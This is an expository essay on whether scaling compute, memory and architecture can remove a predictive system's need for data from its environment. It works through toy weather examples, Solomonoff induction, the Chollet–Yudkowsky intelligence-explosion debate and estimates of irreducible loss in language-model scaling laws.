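# Can more compute, memory and architectural complexity free a predictive system from its environment?

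## What the claim says and what counts as dependence on an environment

A predictive system takes in data and gives probabilities for things it has not yet seen. Weather models and spam filters do this, as do large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which predict text one piece at a time. Much of the recent progress in such systems came from training larger models on more data with more computing power. This raises the question of how far growth inside a system can replace what it takes from outside. Some writers hold that no amount of growth can, because information about the world has to come from the world. Others point to a program that taught itself the board game Go without any record of human play and surpassed every human player. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "depending on the environment" has several meanings.

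### The terms

The *system* is the model, the hardware it runs on, its stored memory and the procedure that trains it. The *environment* is everything outside the system that its predictions are about or that supplies it with data, including people, texts, instruments and other programs. For a language model the environment is mostly writing, and its data about rain comes only from what people have written about rain. The boundary between system and environment has to stay fixed throughout an argument. Otherwise, anyone could define the dependence away by counting the sensors, the internet and the people who label the data as part of the system, even though the model would still rely on them.

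A *prediction* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. When an outcome occurs, its surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. *Loss* is the average surprise over many outcomes, and lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits: 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 6.6 bits for 1/100. *Entropy* is the loss that a predictor with the true probabilities would still have, given the same inputs. A new, informative input lowers the entropy itself. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another.

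Scaling up a system can mean increasing its compute, memory or architectural complexity. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the system performs, in training or in answering. *Memory* includes both the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the working space for recent inputs. *Architectural complexity* is the number and arrangement of a model's parts, which determines what patterns it can represent. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), a paper on intelligence as a physical process, lists three bounds on any real agent: finite memory, finite compute, and finite capacity of the channel that connects the agent to its environment. More chips raise the bounds on memory and compute, but the channel depends on sensors and access. A forecasting centre that buys a hundred times more processors still gets the same readings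 from the same weather stations.

"Compute" also has a looser use in machine learning, which obscures the role of data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, treat compute as a function of the number of training samples and the number of parameters. On this definition, a chart of loss falling as compute grows partly shows the effect of more data. To isolate the effect of compute, one has to hold the data fixed.

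### Three needs and one limit

A predictor needs data to learn the regularities of its subject. No calculation can yield the right probability of rain after a rainy day without some record of how often rain follows rain. If the regularity is simple, the predictor may need data only briefly, and if someone builds the regularity in beforehand, the predictor does not have to learn it.

Even a perfect predictive rule is of little use without observations of the present state. A forecaster with perfect physics but no observations of today's weather can predict only the climate average. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a formal reason why such observations are always partial. It models the system as a small automaton running inside a larger computation, which is its environment. The automaton's size and simulation time generally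 prevent it from taking in information as finely or as quickly as the environment produces it. A larger automaton can observe in finer detail, but it is still part of the environment it observes.

A predictive system needs correction when the world changes or when its model was wrong from the start. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) argues that current AI systems have no mechanism for detecting when their predictions have stopped working, and that this is due to their structure rather than a lack of scale. It proposes a monitor that computes, while the system runs, how much of the total information in the system's observations, actions and outcomes is shared among them. If this diagnosis is right, architecture can help with correction where size alone cannot. But the monitor uses data from the system's interaction with its environment, so a better architecture can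 make better use of that feedback without replacing it.

Some loss is unrelated to these needs. A process may contain randomness that nobody could predict from any available input. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes that in environments close to pure noise, expected loss cannot fall below the entropy rate, the average entropy per step. More data or feedback from the environment would not lower this minimum, so it should not count as dependence on the environment.

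The floor and a missing observation are easy to confuse in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that no system, however intelligent, can predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because there is no reliable, accessible data about people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment. This limit is mostly due to a missing observation, since a close friend who knows more of the relevant facts might predict better than the police. The same is true of a coin toss when the throw isn't measured, although everyone calls it random. The only way to tell the floor from a missing observation is to add an input and see whether the loss falls.

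### A two-state weather process

As a toy example, suppose a place has two kinds of weather, dry and wet, and each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. Over a long period, half the days are wet.

A predictor with this rule and today's state gives probability 0.9 to a repeat. Its expected loss is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits per day. No predictor with the same inputs can do better. Without today's state, the best forecast is one half for each kind of weather, with a loss of 1 bit. The mutual information between today's state and tomorrow's is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

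An old observation improves the prediction much less than a recent one. After n days, the probability that the weather matches the last known state is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, where 0.8 is 2 × 0.9 − 1. If the last observation was made five days before the predicted day, this probability is 0.664 and the loss is about 0.92 bits. The observation then reduces the loss by only about 0.08 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for an observation made the day before.

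Learning the rule takes little data here. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a frequency from counts, adds one to the count of each outcome before dividing. With no data, it gives a repeat a probability of one half, and the expected loss is 1 bit. After ten transitions, nine of them repeats, the probability is 10/12 and the expected loss falls to about 0.495 bits. After a hundred transitions, ninety of them repeats, the loss is within a thousandth of a bit of 0.469.

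Now let the climate shift, so that each day repeats the last with probability 0.6, while the model stays at 0.9.

| Rule in the model | Actual process | Latest observation | Loss, bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | the day before | 0.469 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | five days before | about 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | the day before | about 1.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | the day before | 0.971 |

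The outdated model does worse than guessing because it is confident but wrong on four days in ten, losing 3.3 bits each time. Feedback would expose the fault fairly soon. The gap between 1.42 and 0.971 is about 0.45 bits a day, so twenty days of outcomes typically favour the new rule over the old by around 500 to one. But correcting the model lowers the loss only to 0.971, which is still about half a bit more than in the old climate, because the new climate is less predictable.

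A faster machine reaches the same 0.9 sooner but changes none of these figures. A longer memory can hold more transitions while the rule is still uncertain, but once the model has the rule and today's state, earlier days add nothing to the forecast for tomorrow. A more complex architecture could only look for patterns that this process lacks. However, the example is biased towards this result because its rule is so simple that any computer can fully exploit it. Ordinary text has a lot of structure that a small model fails to extract, so more compute can lower the loss there without new observations. How much of a real system's loss can be reduced this way is an empirical question.

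### Eliminated, reduced or moved

The strong question is whether scaling eliminates a need, so that the system could be cut off from the source for good without making its predictions worse. Two weaker questions are easy to mistake for it. One is whether scaling reduces a need, so that the system reaches the same loss with less from the source. A learner that gets from ten days of data what another gets from a hundred needs a tenth as much data. The other is whether scaling moves a need, so that the same information enters at another time or by another route. If a programmer types 0.9 into the weather model before its first run, the model needs no training data of its own, but somebody had to count wet and dry days earlier. Similarly, a language model that answers chemistry questions without a laboratory draws on the writings of people who had one.

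Most advocates of scaling list data among the things to scale, and few claim that scaling can eliminate a system's dependence on its environment. In 2017, a critic attributed this view to believers in runaway machine intelligence, and one of them replied that he knew of nobody prominent in the field who held it.

### How much experience a mind needs

The idea that a system's surroundings may explain its apparent cleverness is old. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, imagined an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but New Savanna (2023) quotes Simon as saying that "its complexity is really a complexity in the surface of the beach". The blog applies this image to machine learning, comparing the ant to the training procedure, which does little more than guess and adjust, and the beach to the enormous amount of data.

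François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the result far exceeds human ability. Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, culture and surroundings. He then cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and infers that general intelligence does not exist. As supporting evidence, he observes that an octopus is good at being an octopus and that children who grow up without human culture do not acquire human abilities. He concludes that tuning the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up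 a conveyor belt does not raise the output of a whole factory. He adds that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said that neither he nor any major technical voice he knew of claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of its environment. He replied to the theorem that its average gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, unlike the one we live in. In worlds with structure, he argued, some predictors are clearly more general than others. Always predicting 0.73 works only for a coin with that bias, while Laplace's rule works for a coin of any bias after a couple of hundred tosses. A human can also notice that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, which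 Laplace's rule cannot detect.

Yudkowsky's main concession is that, as a mathematical truth, a learner needs "some amount" of experience to get from a broad starting point to a specific problem. He denies that the amount must be large, or that it must take decades rather than days. Chollet's weakest step is from the premise that a mind needs an environment to the claim that the environment is what currently holds minds back. The theorem does not support that step, and the cases of feral children give it little support. As Yudkowsky points out, there was no selection pressure for human development to work without other humans, since other humans were always around, so we cannot use these cases to tell how much information must come from outside.

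Yudkowsky's positive argument rests on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Unlike its predecessor, which started from a large store of human games, AlphaGo Zero started from none and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself. He asks why, if it could surpass all human knowledge of Go this way, a more general system should not surpass the human grasp of reasoning or science. He adds that civilization also learned by a kind of self-play, since it had no aliens to teach it.

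This is where his own case is weakest. The rules of Go are short and exact, and a program can apply them billions of times without error, including the rule that decides who won. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had its whole environment in a few lines of code. Civilization had no such code, so people had to test their theories of disease and motion against patients and planets. Yudkowsky's reply makes a rough allowance for this difference. He imagines researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with computers but no new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress in AI might speed up only fiftyfold. His guess covers one field, which needs few physical experiments, but it shows that he, too, expected isolation from the world to reduce the speedup, though he thought the remaining gain enormous.

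### What a system can improve from the inside

While Chollet argued from examples, the information scientist Sebastian Benthall tried to locate the dependence in a formula. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) takes up a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is constant and there is no intelligence explosion. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows, and Benthall examines this for prediction, a task that all the others require.

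He represents a predictor with Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), in which the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D depends on H's prior probability and on how well H accounts for D. Such a predictor can improve in four ways.

- It can compute the rule more accurately, up to the point where the calculation is exact.
- It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could have a better prior, but Benthall calls the prior unalterable: by definition it holds whatever the agent did not learn from data, so the agent has no intelligent way of revising it.
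- It can get better data, for which he sees no upper bound. But a system cannot collect data purely by itself, because it has to interact with the thing it wants to predict.

The weather predictor fits this scheme well. Even with exact arithmetic, a fast machine and the right rule, it has 1 bit of uncertainty until somebody observes the weather.

Benthall concludes that self-modification alone soon stops producing gains and that the worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced. The first conclusion is sound as a claim about limits, but it leaves open how far existing systems are from exact or efficient inference. If they are very far, they can improve a great deal from inside before any limit matters. Benthall also treats the prior too strictly. An engineer can train a model on thousands of tasks so that it starts the next one with good expectations. Benthall would count this training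 as data from earlier tasks, which is fair, but the system can then handle new problems with far less fresh data than he suggests.

The most serious gap in Benthall's argument is in his summary table, which lists the difficulty of obtaining better data as "Unknown". His case against an explosion depends on data becoming harder to obtain as the system grows more capable, and he offers this only as a possibility. A more capable system might instead design better experiments and learn more from each. Benthall shows that a self-improving system still needs data, but not that this need slows its improvement.

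### What advocates of scaling claim

The best-known statement of the opposing outlook is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor. According to his strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on "all the tasks & data". He also describes applying simple learning algorithms to "diverse experiences" at an enormous scale. The hypothesis therefore includes an environment from the beginning, and scale is supposed to replace clever design by human engineers rather than that environment.

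The argument that text prediction should lead so far is based on the model's loss. People constantly write text that depends on logic, causality and knowledge of how things behave. A model that predicts this text learns the easy patterns first. By Gwern's rough figures, random guessing needs 8 bits per character, and letter frequencies reduce this to around 5. Spelling and punctuation reduce it to 3 or 4, and associations between words to somewhat under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Further gains are tiny and hard to achieve. For example, always choosing the right pronoun after a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Since the model has already learned the easy patterns, the remaining gap must consist of cases that require reasoning and common sense, and a model that closed it would need both.

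The weakest step is from "a model with that loss would understand" to "training will reach that loss". Gwern is frank about this and lists several ways it might have failed: the necessary text might exceed all the text in existence, the models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, or they might use up their capacity on surface facts and never get beyond them. He took GPT-3 as evidence that none of this had happened yet. Even on the most favourable reading, though, the model gets its knowledge of ice cream and freezers from text written by people who owned freezers, so scaling has moved the dependence from the world to the written record.

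Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that are often made together. Their weak hypothesis is that loss on unseen test data falls as a power law of compute, with an exponent between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by between 0.85 and 0.45. Experiments can refute this, and so far the trend has held over a wide range. A pure power law would bring the loss ever closer to zero, so fitted laws usually add a constant, the irreducible loss. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They regard it as unfalsifiable for now because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. Neither hypothesis includes the claim that data becomes unnecessary, and even a perfect fit to the power law would not show this, because compute in their sense includes the amount of training data.

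Six years of much larger models have not changed the basic position. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". In the interview he listed seven things that matter, starting with raw compute, then the quantity of data, then its quality and breadth. Another is a training objective that can keep scaling. One of his two examples is reinforcement learning, in which a model pursues a goal and is rewarded according to the result. Something has to determine whether the model reached the goal. In mathematics and coding a program can often do this, but elsewhere the reward may come from human judgement.

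The fullest recent statement of the claim comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), who ask in *From AGI to ASI* whether AI could go from roughly human level to a level above large organizations of experts. They accept that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text. They think this "data wall" may slow progress rather than fundamentally block it, because compute can help produce data through simulators, through agents that act and record what happens, and through extra computation that improves a model's outputs before they are used in the next round of training. Whether such synthetic data can replace data from the world is a separate, contested question. The proposed methods also affect dependence on the environment differently. A simulator shifts the need for contact with the environment to whoever knew enough to write it, while an agent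 acting in the real world increases that contact.

The same report lists limits on any superintelligence that more compute would not remove: incomplete knowledge, the finite precision of measurements, and experiments that must run in real time because nobody can simulate them well enough. Genewein and colleagues also consider a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with all the science in it dating from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. This thought experiment bears more on current training methods than on every possible one. They also argue that even if a system proposed new physical laws at digital speed, confirming them would still take as long as the chemical or biological processes involved.

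The sceptics of 2026 agree with them on this much. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* grants that compute greatly improves performance in theorem proving, coding and chess, and argues that returns diminish in open-ended settings because the supply of reliable information to reason from is limited. The premise is hard to deny, but it leaves open where the supply runs short and how much a stronger reasoner could still extract from the information already available.

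## What a predictor with unlimited resources would still get wrong

A predictor that could finish any calculation at once, remember every observation it received and represent any pattern would still make errors. Some would come from chance, some from facts it had not been given, and some from patterns it had not yet seen enough of to recognize. No real system with the same inputs can do better, so scaling cannot remove these errors.

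### The two parts of loss

Write p(y) for the true probability of an outcome y, given the inputs, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives it. The model's surprise at y is −log q(y), which equals −log p(y) + log(p(y)/q(y)). Averaging over outcomes as they actually occur gives

loss = H(Y|X) + KL(p‖q).

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the outcome Y given the inputs X. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the inputs, which is the number of extra bits the model loses because its probabilities q differ from the true probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Only this second term depends on the model, so a larger model, a longer training run or a better architecture can lower the divergence but not the entropy. In the weather example, the outdated rule's divergence in the new climate was about 0.45 bits a day.

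Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the same formula and point out that a model can have a large gap without being overconfident. A model is calibrated if, among all the words to which it gives a probability of 70%, 70% do come next. A model that gives each word its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but it uses none of the information in the preceding text. To measure how much of real models' loss comes from poor calibration, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo fitted corrections that could adjust a model's probabilities without seeing the text. Across 45 released models, the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. Another kind of correction might have lowered it further, but the result suggests that the gap consists mainly of information in the context that the models fail to use.

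### Why the floor depends on the inputs

The entropy depends on what the predictor observes, as in the weather example. Adding an input Z changes it from H(Y|X) to H(Y|X,Z). The reduction is the mutual information between Y and Z given X, which is never negative and is zero when Z adds no information about Y beyond what X provides.

How much of a loss is gap and how much is entropy therefore depends on the available inputs. A forecaster who always gives wet weather a probability of one half loses 1 bit a day. If the forecaster has today's weather as an input but ignores it, 0.531 bits of that loss are gap, which a better program would remove. The whole bit is entropy if nobody has observed today's weather, so no program could reduce the loss.

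Entropy also doesn't depend on how hard a calculation is. In a 2023 post, "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is practically impossible if the primes are large enough. But the product determines the primes, so their entropy is zero once the product is known, and all of the model's loss on them is gap. On a list of winning lottery numbers, the loss is all entropy. A present-day model's loss would be roughly 3.3 bits per digit on both lists, so no one could tell from the loss alone that unlimited computing power would let it predict the primes perfectly but wouldn't help with the lottery numbers.

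### The ideal learner

The standard of comparison so far has been the true probabilities. A learner has to find them, and it incurs additional loss in doing so even with unlimited computation. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn them, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every process that a computer program could describe and gives each process ν a starting weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each additional bit therefore halves the weight. The forecast is the weighted average of all the processes' predictions, and after each observation the weights shift towards the processes that predicted it well.

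The guarantee follows in one line. Let M(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of observations x, let μ be the true process, and let K be the length of its shortest program. Since μ is one of the terms in the sum,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The left side of the second inequality is the learner's total surprise, and the right side is K plus the total surprise of someone who knew the true process from the start. The learner's total excess loss is therefore at most K bits, however long the sequence. If K is 1,000 and the sequence has a million observations, the excess averages no more than a thousandth of a bit per observation.

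This is a strong result, but it has limits. A program must be able to describe the true process. The value of K depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes it only by a constant. No machine can carry out the method exactly, because no general procedure can determine what every program will eventually output. The bound also doesn't determine when the learner's errors will occur. If part of the true process governs an event that happens once a century, the learner may predict almost perfectly for decades and lose the remaining bits when the event arrives.

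### Twenty bits that have to come from outside

K is an upper limit, but some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose one of 2^20 rules (1,048,576) is chosen at random, and each rule fixes the answers to a long series of yes-or-no questions. The learner has the list of rules but no information about which one was chosen. Suppose too that each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, so that 1,024 remain after ten answers and only one after twenty. The learner loses 1 bit on each of the first twenty answers and nothing afterwards, for a total of 20 bits.

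No learner can find the right rule in fewer than about twenty answers on average, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A computer that is a million times faster will eliminate the wrong rules a million times sooner, but it has no grounds for choosing among those that remain until the next answer comes in. Computing power does matter when a learner is too slow to check every rule. A learner that can check only a few thousand may need hundreds of answers, and a faster one could bring that number down towards twenty. More computing power therefore reduces the need for data only until the learner reaches the minimum set by the problem.

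The quality of the data affects how long it takes to collect the 20 bits. If only one rule in the list would give the answer "yes" to a question, asking it yields about 0.00002 bits on average. A learner that can choose its questions may therefore need far fewer observations than one that can't. If the answers are wrong one time in ten, each carries at most 0.531 bits, by the same calculation as in the weather example, and the learner needs about 38 of them. If somebody who already knows more narrows the list to 1,024 rules, ten clear answers are enough, because that person's earlier observations supplied the other ten bits.

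### General relativity from a falling apple

In "That Alien Message" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that such a learner could infer a great deal from very little data. The story describes a civilization of exceptionally intelligent humans who decipher a slow message in the flickering of the stars. Yudkowsky then imagined a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' rule and watches the world through a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he claimed, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the leading one. It might even guess the theory from a single frame of a bent blade of grass. His broader point was that human scientists use only a tiny fraction of the information in their observations.

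In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal replied with a post titled "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?" and answered no. Three frames show a patch of colour moving downwards faster and faster. Many laws would produce this motion, including some much simpler than Einstein's, such as constant downward acceleration. General relativity adds complexity without improving the fit, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has no reason to favour it.

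The Solomonoff bound helps show what each position gets right. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. A program containing the equations of a physical theory could be much shorter than that. Yudkowsky's claim would therefore be plausible if only the number of bits received mattered.

However, the bits matter only if they discriminate between theories. Suppose theory A's program is 1,000 bits longer than theory B's. A then starts with a weight 2^1,000 times smaller, and it overtakes B only once its predictions have accumulated over 1,000 fewer bits of surprise than B's. For an apple that falls one metre, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in 10^16, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. The two theories predict the same pixels, so seeing three frames doesn't change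 the odds between them.

Yudkowsky's claim is true if read literally, but only because it is so weak. A Solomonoff learner starts with every computable theory on its list, so general relativity is "under consideration" before the first frame. The three frames can raise both theories of gravity above hypotheses in which apples float, but titotal is right that nobody could *deduce* relativity from them.

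His argument applies only to this scene, though, and does not show that physics needs vast amounts of data. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts from the pull of the known planets, and general relativity accounts for the difference. An ideal learner with an accurate record of the sky could therefore tell the two theories apart using far fewer observations than humanity made before 1915. This supports Yudkowsky's view that humans use evidence much less efficiently than is possible. But the learner would still need the telescope readings, because no amount of thought about the apple could replace them.

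The bound also covers only the prediction of one particular stream of data, so it does not guarantee an understanding of the world. If two theories predict the same stream forever, confusing them adds no prediction error. A machine that watched only falling apples could therefore reach perfect forecasts without ever settling which theory of gravity is true.

### The constant in the scaling laws

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in a text, or can calculate its entropy directly. Researchers usually estimate it by training many models, fitting a formula to their losses and finding where the curve levels off. The irreducible loss, written E, is the level the curve approaches as model size and data both grow without limit.

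The first widely used scaling laws had no such constant. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted pure power laws, though they noted that the loss could not keep falling towards zero because language has some entropy. They also found a point at which their laws contradicted each other. They recommended increasing the data only slowly as compute grew, but on that plan the loss they predicted from compute eventually fell below the loss that the data could support. The curves crossed at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats (about 2.5 bits) per token. They gave these figures with wide margins and conjectured that the crossing might mark the entropy of language. The prediction has not held up, because the contradiction depended on adding data slowly, and later work found that data should grow about as fast as model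 size.

Later in 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, added a constant, E, to the formula for loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They fitted a separate E for images, video, mathematics problems and image-caption pairs. They interpreted E as the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss as the gap between the model's predictions and the data's true distribution. For pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the loss of models with a billion parameters had almost fallen to the fitted E. The same pictures at a higher resolution had a different E, because predicting them was a different task. For text, even the largest models of the time did not give a meaningful estimate of E.

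The best-known estimate for text comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. From more than 400 training runs, they fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink to nothing as N and D grow. If the data stay fixed, the last fraction remains, so the loss reachable on a fixed corpus lies above E. Their value for E was 1.69 nats per token. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the paper, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82.

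The difference of 0.13 in the estimated floor greatly changes how much room for improvement is left. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fits give almost the same loss, 1.94 in the original and 1.97 in the refit. But the original fit puts the model 0.25 nats above the floor and the refit only 0.16, so the estimated room for improvement shrinks by more than a third without any change in the model. Small errors in a fit barely affect predictions near the data but can greatly change the estimated limit.

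### How close the best models are

More recent estimates can be checked against better models. Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors measured loss per byte, which for English text is roughly per character, so that they could compare models that split text into different tokens. For contexts of at most 512 bytes, they extrapolated the losses of released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested in this setting, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a loss of 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, only about 7% of that loss is above the floor.

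A second estimate used web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had already trained on the text. The models could use up to 1,024 tokens of context. The fitted floor was 0.317 nats per byte (0.458 bits), and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334 nats (0.481 bits). With the short contexts of the first estimate, DeepSeek's model had done worse than Kimi's, at 0.682 bits. Both the floor and the ranking of models depend on the context available to the models.

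For comparison, Gwern's 2020 essay put people at roughly 0.7 bits per character. The comparison is loose, because the texts differ and web pages repeat a lot of standard wording. Still, both results suggest that the best models have passed people at the narrow task of guessing the next letter, and that the floor lies well below human performance. Human performance is therefore a poor guide to how far prediction can improve.

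These floors have a firm upper limit, because the entropy cannot exceed a loss that some model has reached with the same inputs, but they have no comparable lower limit. Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors found that floors anywhere from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte fitted the results on recent text acceptably. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334 because DeepSeek's model had already reached that loss. The best model's loss could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 22% above-floor loss that a better predictor could remove. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

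A further comparison shows that the data only weakly constrain the floor. In fits to the loss for 78 combinations of model size and training data, the typical error was 0.0193 bits per byte with the floor fixed at 0.593 bits, 0.0200 with it fixed at 0.638 and 0.0191 with it left free. Moving the floor between the two fixed values changed the error by less than a thousandth of a bit per byte.

A system cannot fully measure how far it is from the floor by checking whether different versions of it agree. Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors studied this with ensembles, groups of similar models whose predictions they pooled. Pooling lowers the loss in proportion to how much the models disagree. The rest of the gap consists of errors that all members share, which disagreement cannot reveal. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, disagreement would account for between 13% and 33% of the gap, depending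 on the family of models, so most of the reducible error would go undetected. These percentages assume a value for E.

### Does E measure entropy?

All these estimates assume a formula that levels off at a constant, and a different formula can give a very different limit. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on program code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a limit, E, of 0.219. The Farseer formula, which lets the benefit of more data vary with model size, gave a limit of 0.0000008, which is effectively zero.

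Farseer also fitted better than Chinchilla, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. On three larger runs that Luo and his colleagues kept out of the fit, Farseer's errors were between 0.1% and 1.0%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for Chinchilla. This is good evidence that Farseer is the better formula for planning a somewhat larger run, but much weaker evidence about the limit, because the lowest loss in the experiment was 0.254, above both proposed floors.

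The formulas disagree at sizes that somebody could test. For a model with a trillion parameters, trained once on the full corpus of 896 billion tokens, the fitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 0.24 and the fitted Farseer formula about 0.08. But at that size, Farseer implies that doubling the data would lower the data-dependent part of the loss by less than 1%, which fits badly with the same paper's main finding that code needs unusually large amounts of data. The Farseer formula was fitted to models hundreds of times smaller, and its prediction that the loss floor vanishes may come from its mathematical form rather than from anything about code.

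Luo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero, but it does not apply to the losses in the experiment, which came from code that the models had not seen. In any finite collection of text, a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice, so each long passage has only one continuation, and in this sense the next token is certain. This is correct, but it concerns the entropy of a record that the model already holds. In a record of a million coin tosses, for example, almost every run of a hundred tosses is unique. A program that has memorized the record can name the toss that follows each run, but it still loses 1 bit on every new toss.

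A positive E is not necessarily entropy either. If every model in the study reads only 512 bytes of context, E can at best estimate the entropy given 512 bytes. A mismatch between training and test data can also raise E. Luo and his colleagues trained on public code and tested on a company's internal code. A model trained on unlimited public code would learn the habits of public programmers perfectly, but its predictions would still be somewhat off where the company's habits differ. Adding the company's code to the training data would remove this part of E, but using a larger model would not.

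| Text | Fitted floor | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Web text with 512-byte contexts (bits per byte) | 0.593 | 0.638 |
| Web pages from August 2026 (bits per byte) | 0.458, possible range 0.375 to 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Code, Chinchilla formula | 0.219 | 0.254 |
| Code, Farseer formula | almost 0 | 0.254 |

The floor certainly exists, because some of what people write depends on events that no earlier text could reveal, but the fits cannot yet establish its height. E is best understood as the value at which a particular formula levels off for a particular family of models, test text and context length. It estimates entropy only if the formula still holds far beyond the largest model in the fit.

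### Tasks with their own ceilings

An average over all text also hides large differences between tasks. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a ceiling for each task as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the intended output Y that the prompt X could resolve. For tomorrow's weather in the toy example, the ceiling is 53% when the predictor is given today's weather and zero when it is given nothing.

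The proof uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with its source. A model turns the prompt into an internal representation and the representation into an answer. Neither step can add information about what the user wanted, so the answer cannot contain more of it than the prompt did. This limit applies to models of any size or architecture.

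Majumdar divides the shortfall below 100% into two parts. The first is due to missing information that somebody could supply, such as a company's existing code or a patient's test results, and can be closed by searching a database or asking the user. The second is due to matters of taste that have no fixed answer, and it remains whatever the input. A formal proof has no shortfall, a medical diagnosis has mostly the first kind, and a poem has a lot of the second. The theory therefore predicts that a model with web search can answer better than a larger model without it, because search raises the highest accuracy the model could reach, while additional parameters only bring the model closer to that limit.

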